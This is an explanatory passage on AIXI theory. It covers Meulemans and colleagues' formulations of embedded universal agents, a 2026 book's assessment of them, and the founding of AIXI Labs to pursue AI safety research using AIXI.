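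The best response that Meulemans and colleagues define does not use the agent's model of itself. The agent uses its universes to predict percepts, but chooses among all possible policies as if it could follow any of them to the end. It may learn that radiation makes it misbehave and still plan as if it will not misbehave. Another version that Meulemans and colleagues define looks a fixed number of steps ahead, then relies on its self-model, and could anticipate the fault. In both versions, actions and percepts still alternate in a fixed order, and the agent has no limit on its computation.

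*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the theory of AIXI today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. It grants that AIXI cannot consider itself part of its environment or consider other AIXI agents in it, and it credits Meulemans and colleagues with having addressed both problems. That credit goes somewhat too far, because although they have a strong claim to have solved the problem of other universal agents, they have solved the problem of embedding only in part.

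The defence of AIXI now also serves AI safety research. In July 2026 Wyeth founded AIXI Labs, a non-profit for such research, with Hutter as research director. AIXI Labs describes AIXI as the leading mathematical model of artificial superintelligence, and wants to use it to strengthen the technical case that building a superintelligence would put humanity's existence at risk. It also plans to develop safety measures that it can prove correct for idealised agents, and then adapt the strongest to agents built on large language models.
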